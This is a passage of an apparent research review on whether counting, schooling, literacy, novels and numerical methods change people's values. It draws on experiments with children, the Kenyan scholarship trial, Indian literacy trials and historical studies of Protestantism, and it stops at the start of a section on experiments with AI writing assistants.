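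This could mean that children value exactness for its own sake, as in the fourth explanation of Rosa's change. Jacobs and colleagues tested this by having both teachers give the lazier puppet seven cookies. If children simply admired counting, they should have been more lenient towards the teacher who counted, but 33 of 48 picked that teacher as the very unfair one. They seem to have treated counting as a sign that the teacher intended the result. Most people already care about intentions, and counting provides new evidence of them.

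Jacobs and colleagues also suggest how an ability could become a value over time. Young children may think only that people who work harder should get more. Once they can make exactly proportional shares, and see others do the same, they may come to expect such shares and think less of rough ones. In a society without exact number words, nobody could check whether shares were proportional, so this expectation might never arise.

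The idea is plausible, but these experiments do not test it. Nearly all the children were old enough to count, so the researchers could not compare them with children who could not yet count. They found no clear change with age in the experiments on counting, as one might expect if the preference grew slowly with practice. Testing the idea properly would mean following children from before they can count until several years after, and asking them at each stage to judge divisions that someone else has made.

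### Adults who have just done sums

Because adults in most countries can count, experimenters have mostly studied the effects of calculating. Wang, Zhong and Murnighan (2014) gave people either a task that involved calculation or a similar one that did not. Afterwards, they divided money with someone else or had a chance to profit from a lie. Those who had calculated behaved more selfishly and lied more. The researchers attributed this to a "calculative mindset" that makes people overlook the social side of a decision.

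Calculation may also make people less generous to individual victims. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) found that people who had just solved arithmetic problems gave less to a named, starving girl than people who had just answered questions about their feelings. Solving the problems did not make people give more to victims they knew only as statistics.

Both experiments concern a state of mind that may last a few minutes, and neither shows that people who are better at mathematics are less generous. The evidence on charity is also less certain than it once seemed. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) repeated two other experiments from the same paper, using hypothetical donations, and found no sign that people give more to an identified victim than to a statistical one. They did not repeat the arithmetic experiment, but its result concerned how people respond to an identified victim, so their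 finding is a reason to be cautious about it.

If these findings hold up, calculation can make adults more selfish even though counting makes children share more fairly. The tasks draw attention to different things. A child who counts two piles of stickers sees that someone has too few, while an adult who has been solving arithmetic problems may treat a sum of money as another problem, in which the aim is to get as much as possible. Years of living with wages, test scores and government statistics could have more lasting effects, but experiments that take less than an hour cannot detect them.

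## Trials and school reforms that measured values

A few trials of education have followed people for a year or more and then asked about their values. The most informative began in western Kenya in 2001, when a Dutch charity offered scholarships to girls at some primary schools but not at others. Four to five years later, researchers asked the young women about domestic violence, respect for authority, democracy, religion and their ethnic group.

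### Why a simple comparison can point the wrong way

In African surveys, people with more schooling express more support for democracy. Schooling may increase that support, but people's values may also affect how long they stay in school. This *reverse causation* can make the correlation misleading about the direction of schooling's effect as well as its size.

Suppose half the girls in a village start out obedient, scoring 8 out of 10 for obedience, and the other half rebellious, scoring 4. Finishing school lowers anyone's score by 2. If teachers tolerate only the obedient girls, those girls finish and end up at 6, while the rebellious ones drop out and stay at 4. In a survey of the adults, school would appear to increase obedience, although it reduces it. If a lottery decided who finished, both groups would have the same mix of girls, and the averages would be 4 for those who finished and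 6 for those who didn't.

The example is close to how Kenyan schools worked at the time. *Education as Liberation?* (Friedman, Kremer and colleagues, 2016) describes classrooms where teachers hit pupils, prefects helped keep order and nobody could challenge a teacher. An elite secondary school expelled Barack Obama's father for being disrespectful, despite his excellent grades.

Friedman and colleagues describe the problem with a simple model. Let R₀ be a child's acceptance of authority, R₁ her acceptance as an adult, and H her education. Then R₁ = R₀ + γH, where γ is the true effect of education. A survey that compares adults with more and less education measures γ plus an extra term, cov(R₀, H)/var(H), which is positive whenever children who accept authority stay in school longer. If γ is negative but smaller in magnitude than the extra term, education will seem to make people more accepting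 of authority. Random assignment removes the extra term because a lottery assigns education regardless of a child's attitudes.

### The scholarship competition

The charity, ICS, worked in Busia, a poor district near the Ugandan border. A computer randomly assigned 34 primary schools to the programme and 35 to a comparison group. In the programme schools, two cohorts of sixth-grade girls competed for awards that went to the top 15 percent in a government exam. For each of the next two years, a winner's school received about $6 for fees and her family about $13 for other costs, a total of about $38 in a country where the average annual income was around $400.

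The competition raised test scores even among girls who had little chance of winning, and among boys, who could not enter. Teachers in the programme schools also turned up more often. When interviewers traced the girls between 2005 and 2007, at ages 17 to 21, those from programme schools still scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher on tests, enough to move an average pupil past about 8 more pupils in every 100. The share who had attended some secondary school was also 8.7 percentage points higher, from a base of 30 percent. The interviewers reached about 82 percent of the girls they looked for, with no clear difference between the two groups, and the analysis included 1,387 girls.

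So the trial compares young women with somewhat more education to others with somewhat less. Almost everyone in both groups could already read, and the trial therefore tests the effects of better and longer schooling more than those of literacy.

### What the young women thought

For many of the questions, each woman chose which of two opposing statements was closer to her view. The table shows the main results on a scale from 0 to 100, as percentages for yes-or-no questions and average scores for graded questions.

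| View or outcome | Comparison group | Change in programme group | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men can beat wives and children who misbehave | 25 | −6.8 | ±4.7 |
| People should respect authority more, rather than question leaders more | 53 | −7.6 | ±5.1 |
| Women should remain subject to traditional customs | 17 | −0.9 | ±4.3 |
| Married, with family involved in choosing the husband | 4.2 | −2.4 | ±2.5 |
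| Democracy is preferable to any other government | 69 | −0.5 | ±6.9 |
| Ethnic identity is *not* "very important" to her | 11 | −3.3 | ±3.9 |
| Religious identity is *not* "very important" to her | 1.4 | +0.5 | ±1.2 |
| Violence is sometimes necessary for a just cause | 23 | +5.9 | ±5.7 |

The clearest changes were in attitudes to authority. Acceptance of domestic violence fell by about a quarter, and the women became more inclined to question leaders. They were also less satisfied with Kenya's government, economy and democracy. Friedman and colleagues' index combining the four questions about political authority fell by 0.24 standard deviations, and a similar index of how far women accepted limits on their own autonomy fell by 0.18.

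The fall in marriages that families had helped to arrange points the same way, with the advantage that it measures what the women did instead of what they told an interviewer. Women from programme schools were as likely as the others to have chosen a husband themselves. But few women in either group had married, so the result depends on a few dozen marriages.

The finding on political violence is weaker. The change is clear when the researchers count how many women agreed with the statement, but not when they account for how strongly the women agreed or disagreed. The finding on ethnic identity is also weaker. Attachment seemed to grow, and the change comes closer to being clear without the 43 women interviewed in an election year, nearly all of whom called their ethnicity very important.

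Some of these answers may reflect new beliefs and not new values. Women from programme schools read newspapers a little more often and could name more politicians. Someone who learns more about a corrupt government may become dissatisfied with it without changing what she wants. Views on political violence may also reflect beliefs, since whether it is "sometimes necessary" depends partly on whether peaceful methods work. The women who doubted Kenyan democracy may just have been better informed. Within a year of the last interviews, observers accused the president of stealing an election, and the protests turned violent.

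The answers about domestic violence are harder to explain by knowledge of politics, because no fact about politics bears on whether a man has the right to beat his wife. They may be the study's best evidence of a changed value. If educated women had only been giving the answers they thought interviewers wanted, one would expect them to have praised democracy more too, and they did not.

### Which theory of education fits best

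Friedman and colleagues tested three theories of how education affects values. Modernisation theorists expect education to weaken ties to tribe and religion and to strengthen support for democracy. Other scholars, such as the economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis, argue that schools train people to obey. The third theory is that education gives people, especially the disadvantaged, a desire to run their own lives.

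The evidence supports the obedience theory least. Kenyan schools demanded a lot of obedience, so the effect was likely to appear there, but women with more schooling became less deferential at home and in politics.

The autonomy theory fits the results best, with one reservation. Women from programme schools wanted more control, but they were no more interested in public affairs, no more likely to say they would vote, and no more active in community groups. They also felt no more able to change things. Friedman and colleagues suggest that violence came to seem more acceptable because the women had higher expectations but no faith in peaceful means.

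They conclude that the results count against modernisation theory too, but the trial was too small to show this for democracy. Among the comparison women, those with test scores one standard deviation higher averaged 0.34 higher on support for democracy. The programme raised test scores by only about 0.2 standard deviations. Even if education caused the entire difference in support, the programme would have raised support by only about 0.07, and the margin of error was nearly three times as large. Effects on religion were just as hard to test, because almost every woman in both groups called religion very important.

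Friedman and colleagues also use the trial to estimate how attitudes to authority affect test scores. In the comparison group, women who scored one standard deviation higher on tests were 0.18 standard deviations less satisfied with authority. The corresponding figure from the experiment is 1.15, which they get by dividing the programme's effect on satisfaction by its effect on test scores. They explain the gap by supposing that girls who resist authority leave school early, which makes educated women look more accepting of authority than education alone would make them. They estimate that a girl one standard deviation more accepting of authority ends up with test scores about half a standard deviation higher.

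This calculation assumes that the programme changed attitudes only through the learning that test scores measure. If keener teachers or the move to secondary school also changed how girls saw authority, then 1.15 is too high, and so is the estimate of reverse causation. The experiment is good evidence of the direction of the programme's effects, but much weaker evidence of how much a given amount of learning changes a person.

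### Dividing money that someone else earned

In 2008 some of the same women took part in an experiment with real money. An earlier study of Kenyan villagers by one of the researchers, reported in *How Fair Shares Compare* (Jakiela 2014), had found that people generally did not reward others for their effort, but that more educated people did. People from villages closer to the road also rewarded effort, so the apparent effect of schooling might have come from contact with markets. The scholarship trial offered a way to test whether schooling itself made a difference.

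*You've earned it* (Jakiela, Miguel and te Velde, 2015) compared 45 women from programme schools with 56 from comparison schools. Each was paired with an anonymous partner in another room. Everyone had ten minutes to earn money by clicking a handheld counter, at 30 shillings for every 200 clicks. Before starting, each woman decided how to divide her partner's earnings between the two of them for each of twenty amounts the partner might earn. The researchers then picked one room at random and carried out the decisions made there.

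Women from programme schools left their partners 36.4 percent of the money on average, and the others left 30.0 percent. Jakiela and colleagues interpret this as greater respect for what other people have earned. To check whether the programme had simply made women more generous, they ran a version with 40 women in which nobody had worked for the money. In that version, women from programme schools gave slightly less than the others, 16.6 percent against 19.0 percent. Women from programme schools also did not expect their partners to leave them more, so they were not just returning a kindness they expected.

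The gap is uncertain, although it looks very reliable in the paper's simplest statistical test. That test counts 2,020 decisions as separate, but only 101 women made them. When the researchers group the decisions by school and year, the margin of error puts the gap between about zero and 13 percentage points. The estimate stays above zero after adjusting for age, ethnic group and the room each woman sat in. Without the 15 scholarship winners, the programme group's average drops to 33.9 percent.

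It is also unclear which value changed. A woman who fully respected her partner's earnings would have taken none of them, yet both groups took most of the money. The biggest difference was in exactly equal splits, which made up 19 percent of decisions in the programme group and 9 percent in the other. An equal split follows a norm of equality, under which each person's share is the same however hard the partner worked. The trial with unearned money, which was very small, suggests that the partner's work did matter. Better arithmetic could also make exact halves easier to find, much as counting helps preschoolers share evenly, but that alone would not explain why the women left more money overall.

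Even so, this is some of the best evidence that education changed a preference. Generosity cost the women money, and they were not answering questions about politics, where people may say what they think the interviewer wants to hear.

### Teaching mothers to read in India

The Kenyan girls were already in school. To isolate the effects of literacy, researchers need people who learn to read without going to school, as Vai men do when they learn their script from friends. Adult classes come fairly close, and organisers can assign people to them at random.

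*The Impact of Maternal Literacy and Participation Programs* (Banerji, Berry and Shotland, 2017) reports such a trial in 480 villages in Bihar and Rajasthan, the Indian states with the lowest female literacy. The 8,888 mothers in the study had spent less than a year in school on average. The researchers randomly assigned the villages to four equal groups. In one, volunteers offered mothers daily classes in reading and arithmetic. In another, staff visited mothers at home each week with a worksheet for their child and advice on how to help. A third group got both programmes, and the fourth got neither. Rukmini Banerji heads Pratham, the organisation that ran the programmes, but she took no part in collecting or analysing the data.

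The mothers learned less from the classes than the organisers had hoped. About 40 percent of the mothers said they had ever attended one, but according to the volunteers' records 76 percent had. The average mother attended about 25 classes in a year. Language scores rose by 0.07 standard deviations and arithmetic scores by 0.12, mostly because more mothers could recognise letters and single digits. Few of them can have learned to read a newspaper, so the trial provides little evidence about the effects of reading well.

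The researchers asked the mothers whether they had a say in household purchases and in their children's schooling. The classes alone had no clear effect on an index of these answers (an estimated increase of 0.04 standard deviations, with a margin of error of 0.07). A broader index of 26 questions, which the researchers had listed before they saw the results, rose by 0.07. But it also covers how freely women move around, how well they handle market transactions and how happy they are. A woman who had learned to count her change would score higher on it even if her values had not changed.

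One result looks more like a change in values. In villages with classes, the share of mothers who said they were responsible for their children's education rose by 4.1 percentage points. But it also rose by 3.0 points in villages with home visits alone, which taught the mothers almost no reading. In both programmes, someone from outside paid attention to the mothers, and the home visitors also treated them as part of their child's education. This may have mattered more than learning to read.

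Besides teaching literacy, the volunteers presented a short text for discussion each week, on subjects such as family health, women's jobs and government programmes. Two of the 34 topics concerned girls' education. If the mothers' views had changed a great deal, nobody could have told whether the literacy teaching or the discussions had changed them.

A second randomised trial with mothers in rural India found broader effects. *The Impact of an Adult Education Program* (Maertens, 2021) reports that a year later the mothers were more confident with people outside the family, moved around more freely, had some more bargaining power at home and knew more about health. Confidence and bargaining power are closer to new abilities than to new values, since a woman who now travels to town may have wanted to go all along. The programme probably also included more than reading. The 2021 paper calls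 it adult education, although *The Impact of an Adult Literacy Program on the Next Generation* (Deshpande, Ksoll and colleagues, 2020), which appears to be an earlier account of the same trial, calls it a literacy programme.

### Laws that kept children in school

Governments sometimes create a *natural experiment*, in which otherwise similar people face different conditions without a researcher arranging it. When a law raises the school-leaving age, for example, children slightly too old to be covered can still leave early, while those slightly younger have to stay. Both groups should contain obedient and rebellious children in about the same proportions, so reverse causation is not a problem.

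In 1997 Turkey raised compulsory schooling from five years to eight. In *For the Love of the Republic* (2012), Selim Gulesci and Erik Meyersson compared women born just before and just after the birth-date cut-off for the new law. The law gave women about one more year of schooling on average. By 2008 the younger women were less religious and had more say over marriage and contraception.

The greater say over marriage resembles the Kenyan result, but the decline in religion has no counterpart there. One reason may be what the schools taught. The Turkish law also closed the middle grades of the country's religious schools, so it changed the kind of education children received as well as the amount. Kenyan schools taught religion as a subject and often sponsored religious youth groups. More time in a secular school is a different treatment from more time in a religious one, even if pupils learn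 to read equally well in both.

Canada's provinces raised their school-leaving ages at different times in the twentieth century. Daniel Hungerman used these changes in *The Effect of Education on Religion* (2014) and found that an extra year of schooling made people about 4 percentage points less likely to identify with any religion later in life. The estimate applies to people who stayed in school only because the law required it, and they may differ from those who would have stayed anyway.

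These children could read long before they reached the school-leaving age, so basic literacy cannot explain the change. More advanced reading might, and so might science lessons, better jobs or a move away from their parents' church. The schooling law affects all of these, so comparing birth dates cannot separate their effects.

### Everything else that comes with school

The Kenyan programme also changed several things at once. A girl from a programme school was more likely to have attentive teachers and to see other girls honoured in public. If she went on to secondary school, she may have boarded with girls from elsewhere and expected to earn more. A young woman who can support herself can refuse a husband her parents have chosen. If she had never wanted an arranged marriage, schooling gave her the power to act on a value she already held.

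To test whether prizes or learning mattered more, Friedman and colleagues repeated the analysis without the girls who had started with the highest scores. The effects on autonomy and authority remained, although the effect on authority was smaller. This check is limited because it removed only about 2 percent of the girls, and by the paper's own figures most of the winners would have remained in the analysis. A better check compares schools where many girls were likely to win with schools where few were. On eight of ten outcomes, the programme's effects did not clearly depend on how many girls were likely to win, which makes public honours an unlikely explanation for most of the results. This comparison does not separate the effect of reading from the effects of teachers, friends or job prospects.

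Together, the studies make it likely that education can change values, especially how far young women defer to husbands, parents and leaders. The changes are moderate. In Kenya, the programme lowered the average score for acceptance of domestic violence from 25 to about 18 out of 100. The evidence that literacy alone changes values is much weaker, because the trial that came closest to isolating its effect taught most of the mothers very little.

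Schooling also doesn't always change values in the direction that schools intend. Kenyan schools used official textbooks to teach pupils to put the nation above tribe, and they demanded obedience. Women who had more of this schooling became less obedient and showed no sign of caring less about their ethnic group. Companies that train AI assistants also choose values for them to express, but the Kenyan result is a reason to measure how users' values change instead of assuming that they will move towards the assistant's.

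## Historical records of reading, novels and official numbers

The Kenyan scholarship trial followed girls for four to five years, but some of the best-known claims about tools and values concern changes that took centuries. In *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1904–05), the sociologist Max Weber argued that Protestants in Germany were richer than Catholics because of the value they placed on work. Luther had taught that everyday work was a calling, a task God had given each person. Calvinists also believed that God had already decided whom to save, and they came to see success at work as a sign that he had chosen them. On this account, Protestants worked hard and saved money because they thought it was right, and became rich as a result.

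In *Was Weber Wrong?*, Becker and Woessmann (2009) offer a different explanation. Luther wanted every Christian to read the Bible, so he told rulers to build schools and parents to send their children to them. Children who learned to read for religious reasons could later use the skill to keep accounts or follow written instructions. Literacy would then have raised Protestants' earnings, whatever they thought about hard work.

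### Protestant literacy in Prussia

In 1871 the Prussian census asked for the first time whether people could read and write. In the average county 87.5 percent of people aged ten or over could do both, but in one county only 37.4 percent could. Literacy was about 8 percentage points higher in all-Protestant counties than in all-Catholic ones. That gap could be misleading about the effect of Protestantism. For instance, rich regions may have had less reason to break with the Catholic Church, and could later afford better schools. If so, the simple comparison would understate how much Protestantism raised literacy.

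Becker and Woessmann deal with this by using an *instrument*, something that made some counties more Protestant but had no other connection to their literacy or wealth. Their instrument is distance from Wittenberg, the town where Luther taught. Students came to hear him and took his ideas home as preachers. Because travel was slow, the Reformation spread outwards roughly in a circle. In 1871 the Protestant share of the population was still about 9.5 percentage points lower for every 100 kilometres from Wittenberg. Most people's ancestors had not chosen their religion, since each ruler decided it for the whole territory.

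Suppose two counties differ only in that one is 100 kilometres closer to Wittenberg. The closer one should have a Protestant share 9.5 percentage points higher. If its literacy rate is also 1.8 points higher, and distance matters only through religion, then the larger Protestant share raised literacy by 1.8 points. At that rate, going from no Protestants to all Protestants would raise literacy by about 19 points, which is roughly what Becker and Woessmann found. They also found no sign that places near Wittenberg already had more schools, universities, monasteries or large towns before 1517.

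Using the same method, Becker and Woessmann estimate that an all-Protestant county paid 0.59 marks more income tax per person than an all-Catholic one, or about 30 percent of the average. They had no second instrument that affected literacy but not religion, so they used the ordinary statistical link between literacy and tax revenue to estimate how much of this gap came from literacy. The 19 extra points of literacy went with 0.46 marks of extra tax, almost four-fifths of the gap. When they measured prosperity by the share of people working outside farming, literacy accounted for the entire gap.

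After this adjustment, 0.12 marks of the gap remain for everything else about Protestantism to explain, including any work ethic. But the margin of error is 0.44 marks either way, so literacy might explain all of the gap or hardly any of it.

Edwards (2017), in *Did Protestantism Promote Economic Prosperity via Higher Human Capital?*, argues that distance from Wittenberg is a bad instrument because it also reflects differences between regions. Landlords in eastern Prussia kept much of their feudal power long after serfdom formally ended, while those in the Rhineland had lost it early and industry grew sooner there. Edwards reanalysed 334 counties, controlling for region and using school enrolment in 1816 as an instrument for literacy. The effect of Protestantism on literacy fell to about 9 points, and its effect on tax revenue was no longer clear. Protestantism was still associated with higher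 pay for teachers and more work outside farming, but literacy did not explain either.

Edwards also argues that the instrument must fail because Protestantism affects literacy. This objection is weaker than the one about regions, because any income that Protestants gained by learning to read is part of the total effect that Becker and Woessmann want to measure. FORRT's *Was Weber Wrong?*, an entry in a database of replications, lists the outcome as mixed because Edwards reproduced the original numbers exactly but challenged their robustness.

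The Protestant lead in reading has held up better than the explanation of Protestant wealth. Becker and Woessmann still found a lead of 7 points when they compared counties within the same district, which removes most regional differences.

### Whether a work ethic remains

Even if literacy explained the whole income gap, Weber could still be partly right. The Prussian records don't show what people valued. When Becker and Woessmann subtract the contribution of literacy, they also subtract the effects of anything else children picked up while learning to read. In 1886 more than 95 percent of pupils attended single-denomination schools. If Protestant schools taught that idleness was a sin, and their pupils earned more because they believed it, the calculation would count the extra income as an effect of literacy.

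Becker and Woessmann accept that Protestants may have become more literate partly because of a different work ethic. In a comment also called *Was Weber Wrong?*, Schaltegger and Torgler point out that the study leaves open whether such an ethic existed. They find that both religion and education are related to people's work ethic today. The Prussian study does show that a skill could have produced a pattern that Weber attributed to a value. Rosa's case has the same ambiguity.

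Evidence from western Switzerland bears more directly on values. In 1536 Bern conquered Vaud and made it Protestant, while neighbouring Fribourg stayed Catholic. Basten and Betz (2013), in *Beyond Work Ethic*, compared modern referendum votes on either side of the old border between them. They estimate that Protestantism lowers the vote for more leisure by 14 percentage points, for redistribution by 5 and for government intervention in the economy by 7. An earlier version of the study, listed by the ECB, gave 13, 3 and 11, so the leisure estimate changed least.

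Votes are good evidence because they are secret and have real consequences. But people also vote in their own interest. IZA's *Capitalism and religion* describes research in which Swiss Protestants were more likely than Catholics to be entrepreneurs, and employers have a financial reason to oppose longer holidays. Comparing votes across the border also can't separate the effect of a Protestant ethic from that of literacy, because Protestant rulers brought both their doctrine and their schools. The comparison makes a lasting difference in preferences likely, but doesn't establish its cause.

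Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Spenkuch (2017) found that Protestants in Germany work longer hours than Catholics but do not earn more per hour, which fits a difference in work ethic better than a difference in skill. Kersting, Wohnsiedler and Wolf (2020) found no difference in savings between Protestant and Catholic counties in nineteenth-century Prussia. Andersen and colleagues (2017) studied the Cistercians, a Catholic order of monks who prized hard work and thrift. In parts of Europe that once had Cistercian monasteries, people today are more likely to say that children should learn hard work and thrift. Medieval monks seldom taught the general population to read, so if the monasteries caused this difference, a work ethic can spread without mass literacy.

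Joseph Henrich opens his book on Western psychology with literacy's effects on the brain. He uses the Prussian study to show that Protestantism spread reading, and adds evidence from missions in his Nautilus essay. In Africa, literacy is about 16 points higher in regions that had early Protestant missions than in those with Catholic ones. Around the borders of Paraguay, Argentina and Brazil, literacy is higher near former Jesuit missions, which emphasised schooling, but not near Franciscan ones.

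Henrich attributes most of the change in values to causes other than literacy, however. His main cause is family structure, according to the anthropologist T. M. Luhrmann, who reviewed his book in The American Scholar's *Varieties of Experience*. The medieval Church banned marriage between close relatives and insisted that people choose their own spouses. Henrich thinks this weakened extended families, so that people dealt more with strangers and came to favour rules that applied to everyone. Luhrmann also reports an objection from her husband, Richard Saller, a historian of Rome who has argued that Romans already lived in families of this kind before Christianity.

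One of Henrich's examples shows why his explanation needs more than literacy. Students read about a man who disliked his parents but still phoned them and sent them birthday presents. Protestant students disapproved of him more than Jewish students did, because they cared more about his feelings and less about his actions. All of these students could read, and for centuries before Luther, Jewish communities had expected fathers to teach their sons to read the Torah. The difference is more likely to come from what each tradition teaches than from reading itself.

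### Novels and human rights

The historian Lynn Hunt gives what people read a much larger role. In *Inventing Human Rights* (2007), she argues that eighteenth-century novels helped readers see people of a different rank or sex as their equals. Samuel Richardson's *Pamela* (1740), for example, consists mostly of letters from a young servant whose master is trying to seduce her. His *Clarissa* and Rousseau's *Julie* are also novels in letters. A gentleman who wept over Pamela's letters was treating a servant's feelings as similar to his own. Hunt thinks this experience made it easier to believe in equal rights, which Americans called "self-evident" in the Declaration of Independence in 1776 and the French proclaimed in 1789.

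The timing seems to fit. By Hunt's count, French publishers published 8 new novels in 1701, 52 in 1750 and 112 in 1789. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), Steven Pinker takes up the argument as he tries to explain why European states gave up judicial torture and cruel punishments, and why many people turned against slavery. He points out that books became cheaper and literacy spread before most of these reforms, so the reforms cannot have caused those changes. He regards the growth of reading as the best candidate for an outside cause.

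But many other things grew in the same decades, including newspapers, long-distance trade and religious movements. Some reforms also came too early for novels like *Pamela* to have caused them. England issued its last known torture warrant in 1640, a century before *Pamela*. Frederick the Great sharply restricted torture in Prussia within days of becoming king in 1740, several months before the novel appeared. The legal historian John Langbein offers another explanation in *Torture and the Law of Proof* (1977). Courts on the European continent had relied on torture because the law required a confession or two eyewitnesses for the most serious punishments. Once judges could punish people on weaker evidence, they had less need for confessions. If Langbein is right, a new reasoning norm caused much of the change that Hunt attributes to sympathy.

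Sympathy with characters in novels also did not reliably extend to real people. Thomas Jefferson recommended fiction in 1771 to strengthen virtue, yet he owned hundreds of enslaved people during his life. Quakers warned their members against novels, but they were among the first to campaign against slavery and made up nine of the twelve founders of Britain's abolition society in 1787. Their example suggests that people did not need novels to oppose slavery, but it doesn't show that literacy was unnecessary, because most Quakers could read.

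Historians could test Hunt's claim more directly by comparing similar British towns that got lending libraries at different times. If novels widened sympathy, towns with earlier libraries should have sent more petitions against the slave trade. Even if they did, novels may have changed readers' beliefs about what servants or slaves felt, without changing their view that suffering matters.

### Experiments on fiction and empathy

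Psychologists can at least test whether fiction makes people better at understanding others. Kidd and Castano (2013) reported in *Science* that reading a few pages of literary fiction did. They randomly assigned people to read literary fiction or, depending on the experiment, popular fiction, non-fiction or nothing. Participants then looked at photographs of eyes and chose the word that best described what each person was feeling. In the first experiment, literary fiction readers got about two more right out of 36 than non-fiction readers.

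Other researchers could not reproduce the result. Panero, Weisberg and colleagues (2016) tested almost 800 people and found no benefit from reading a single passage. Kidd and Castano replied that some participants had gone through the texts too quickly to have read them. Samur, Tops and Koole (2018) ran four more experiments with about 1,000 people and also found no benefit. In the same year, Camerer, Dreber and colleagues published repeats of 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, and Kidd and Castano's was one of the eight whose results did not replicate.

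Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, give a slightly more positive picture. Dodell-Feder and Tamir (2018) pooled 14 experiments on fiction and social understanding and found an average improvement of about 0.15 standard deviations. Wimmer, Currie and colleagues (2024) pooled 70 experiments on a wider range of mental abilities and found an average of 0.14. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person who has just read fiction will outscore one who hasn't about 54 times in 100. The advantage was smaller when the comparison group read non-fiction, so some of it may come from reading in general.

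People who have read a lot of fiction over their lives also do somewhat better on tests of social understanding. But Wimmer and colleagues found that a habit of reading fiction is more strongly correlated with verbal ability than with empathy. The test that uses photographs of eyes depends on vocabulary, since participants need to know words such as "aghast".

None of this measures values directly. Someone can be good at reading other people's feelings and use that skill to cheat them. Feeling for someone can even conflict with treating people equally, as Batson, Klein and colleagues showed in 1995. They told participants about a seriously ill girl on a waiting list for treatment and let them move her ahead of other children, some of whom needed help more. About a third of the people who had tried to stay objective moved her up, compared with nearly three-quarters of those who had imagined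 her feelings. Human rights are supposed to protect the other children too, so sympathy with a character in a novel like *Pamela* isn't enough on its own to produce a declaration of rights.

Vezzali, Stathi and colleagues (2015) came closer to testing values. They studied 34 Italian schoolchildren who met for six weeks to read and discuss passages from the Harry Potter books. Some children read passages about prejudice and others read neutral ones. Those who read about prejudice had better attitudes towards immigrants afterwards, but only if they identified with Harry. The study is small, and an adult led the discussions, so the children may have learned what answer the adult wanted. If the result is real, the effect depended on what the passages were about, because both groups read the same series.

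### How numbers became a standard of impartiality

The experiments showed that children use counting to divide things more evenly. The historian Theodore Porter studied a much larger change, in which governments came to treat calculation as proof that a decision was fair. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), he argues that officials turn to strict numerical rules mainly when they lack other people's trust. An unelected official can answer an accusation of favouritism by pointing to a calculation that anyone could check.

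Porter's main example is cost-benefit analysis in the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and flood defences. In 1936 Congress required the benefits of federal flood projects to exceed their costs, whoever received the benefits. Railways, power companies and rival government agencies had reasons to attack the Corps's plans, so its engineers needed figures they could defend at a hostile hearing. They worked out increasingly detailed rules about what to count. Other agencies had different rules, and in 1950 a joint committee proposed a common set. Economists then developed the method further and applied it to other kinds of policy. In 1981 President Reagan ordered federal agencies to do cost-benefit analyses of all major regulations.

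A value can become part of a method of calculation. Suppose a levee costs $10 million and will prevent $600,000 of flood damage a year for 50 years. Analysts usually discount future money by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. At 3 percent a year, the benefits are worth about $15.4 million today, so the levee passes. At 7 percent, they are worth about $8.3 million, so it fails. The choice of percentage is partly a moral one, because it determines how much weight the analysis gives people who will live behind the levee decades from now, but readers of the final report may see only whether the project passed.

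Skill with numbers did not produce this norm by itself. French state engineers had excellent mathematical training and pioneered ways to measure the benefits of roads and bridges. But they belonged to a secure elite that the government trusted, so they could combine calculation with their own judgement. British actuaries, who calculated insurance risks for a living, told a parliamentary committee in 1853 that no fixed formula could replace an experienced actuary's discretion. If numeracy alone made people demand strict numerical rules, these two groups should have been among the first to want them.

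Porter's account is better evidence of a new reasoning norm than of a new value. People wanted officials to be impartial long before 1936, but a calculation became the accepted way to show impartiality, and an experienced engineer's word no longer seemed enough. Officials who need to defend an unpopular decision could use an AI system in a similar way, especially if the public thinks the system is neutral.

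Some officials may have gone further and come to value the method for its own sake. In *The Struggle for Water* (1998), the sociologist Wendy Espeland describes a long dispute over the Orme Dam in Arizona, which would have flooded land belonging to the Yavapai people. Older engineers at the federal Bureau of Reclamation were attached to the dam. A newer group of staff cared more about making the decision rationally, by scoring each option on a common scale. The Yavapai objected to putting their land on that scale at all, because they did not think money could replace it. The government dropped the plan for the dam in 1981.

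The newer staff are the closest example here of people coming to value a tool for its own sake, although those who already cared about rational procedure may have been more likely to take such jobs.

### Long time spans and missing comparisons

The newer staff in Espeland's study joined an organisation where formal analysis was already a legal requirement. They could learn to respect it from their training and colleagues, without going through the disputes that had made the Corps adopt it decades earlier. An hour-long experiment, or even a five-year trial, is too short to show a norm passing from a law into job training and then to a new generation. Historical records can show this, as well as how long a difference lasts. *Legacies of the Reformation* (Ortiz-Covarrubias, 2026) finds that historically Catholic places in Germany still vote more for the centre-right Union parties than nearby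 historically Protestant places.

In the Kenyan trial, the comparison schools showed what would probably have happened without the scholarships. Historians cannot observe eighteenth-century France without novels, or Prussia without a religion that told everyone to read. They have to find substitutes, such as Fribourg for a Catholic Vaud or French engineers for American ones, and these places and groups also differed in other ways. Large datasets only partly solve the problem. Becker and Woessmann had records from 452 counties, but all of those counties went through a single Reformation that started in one town.

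## Experiments on people who write and reason with AI

Researchers who study AI assistants can choose at random who gets an assistant and who works alone, whereas historians cannot randomly assign who read novels in eighteenth-century France. One remaining problem is that people's answers to moral questions change even when nobody is trying to influence them.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Each patient had eight listed features, such as years on the waiting list, number of children and past violent crimes. People could take part in up to five sessions of 60 choices each over about two weeks. Six choices came up twice in every session, with the patients and features in a new order so that people would not recognise the repeats.

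Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, about 6 to 20 percent of answers to a repeated choice differed from the person's usual answer. People were most consistent when nearly every feature favoured the same patient. Someone who randomly departs from their usual answer 20 percent of the time will give different answers on two occasions about 32 percent of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2).

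Some of the variation may have been more than noise. Many of the steadier participants gradually relied more on whichever feature they considered most important. They may have been working out what they really thought or getting tired, and their choices alone cannot show which.

Suppose 100 people make one of the harder choices before and after a month of using an AI assistant, and 32 of them switch. The assistant probably had an effect if 26 switch to the option it favours and 6 switch away, but probably not if 16 switch in each direction. Researchers therefore have to look at the direction of the changes, or compare them with changes among people who had no assistant.

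### Writing with an assistant that takes sides

The experiment that started this line of research measured attitudes, which are overall judgements for or against something, such as nuclear power. An attitude depends on beliefs as well as values, so it can change while a person's values stay the same.

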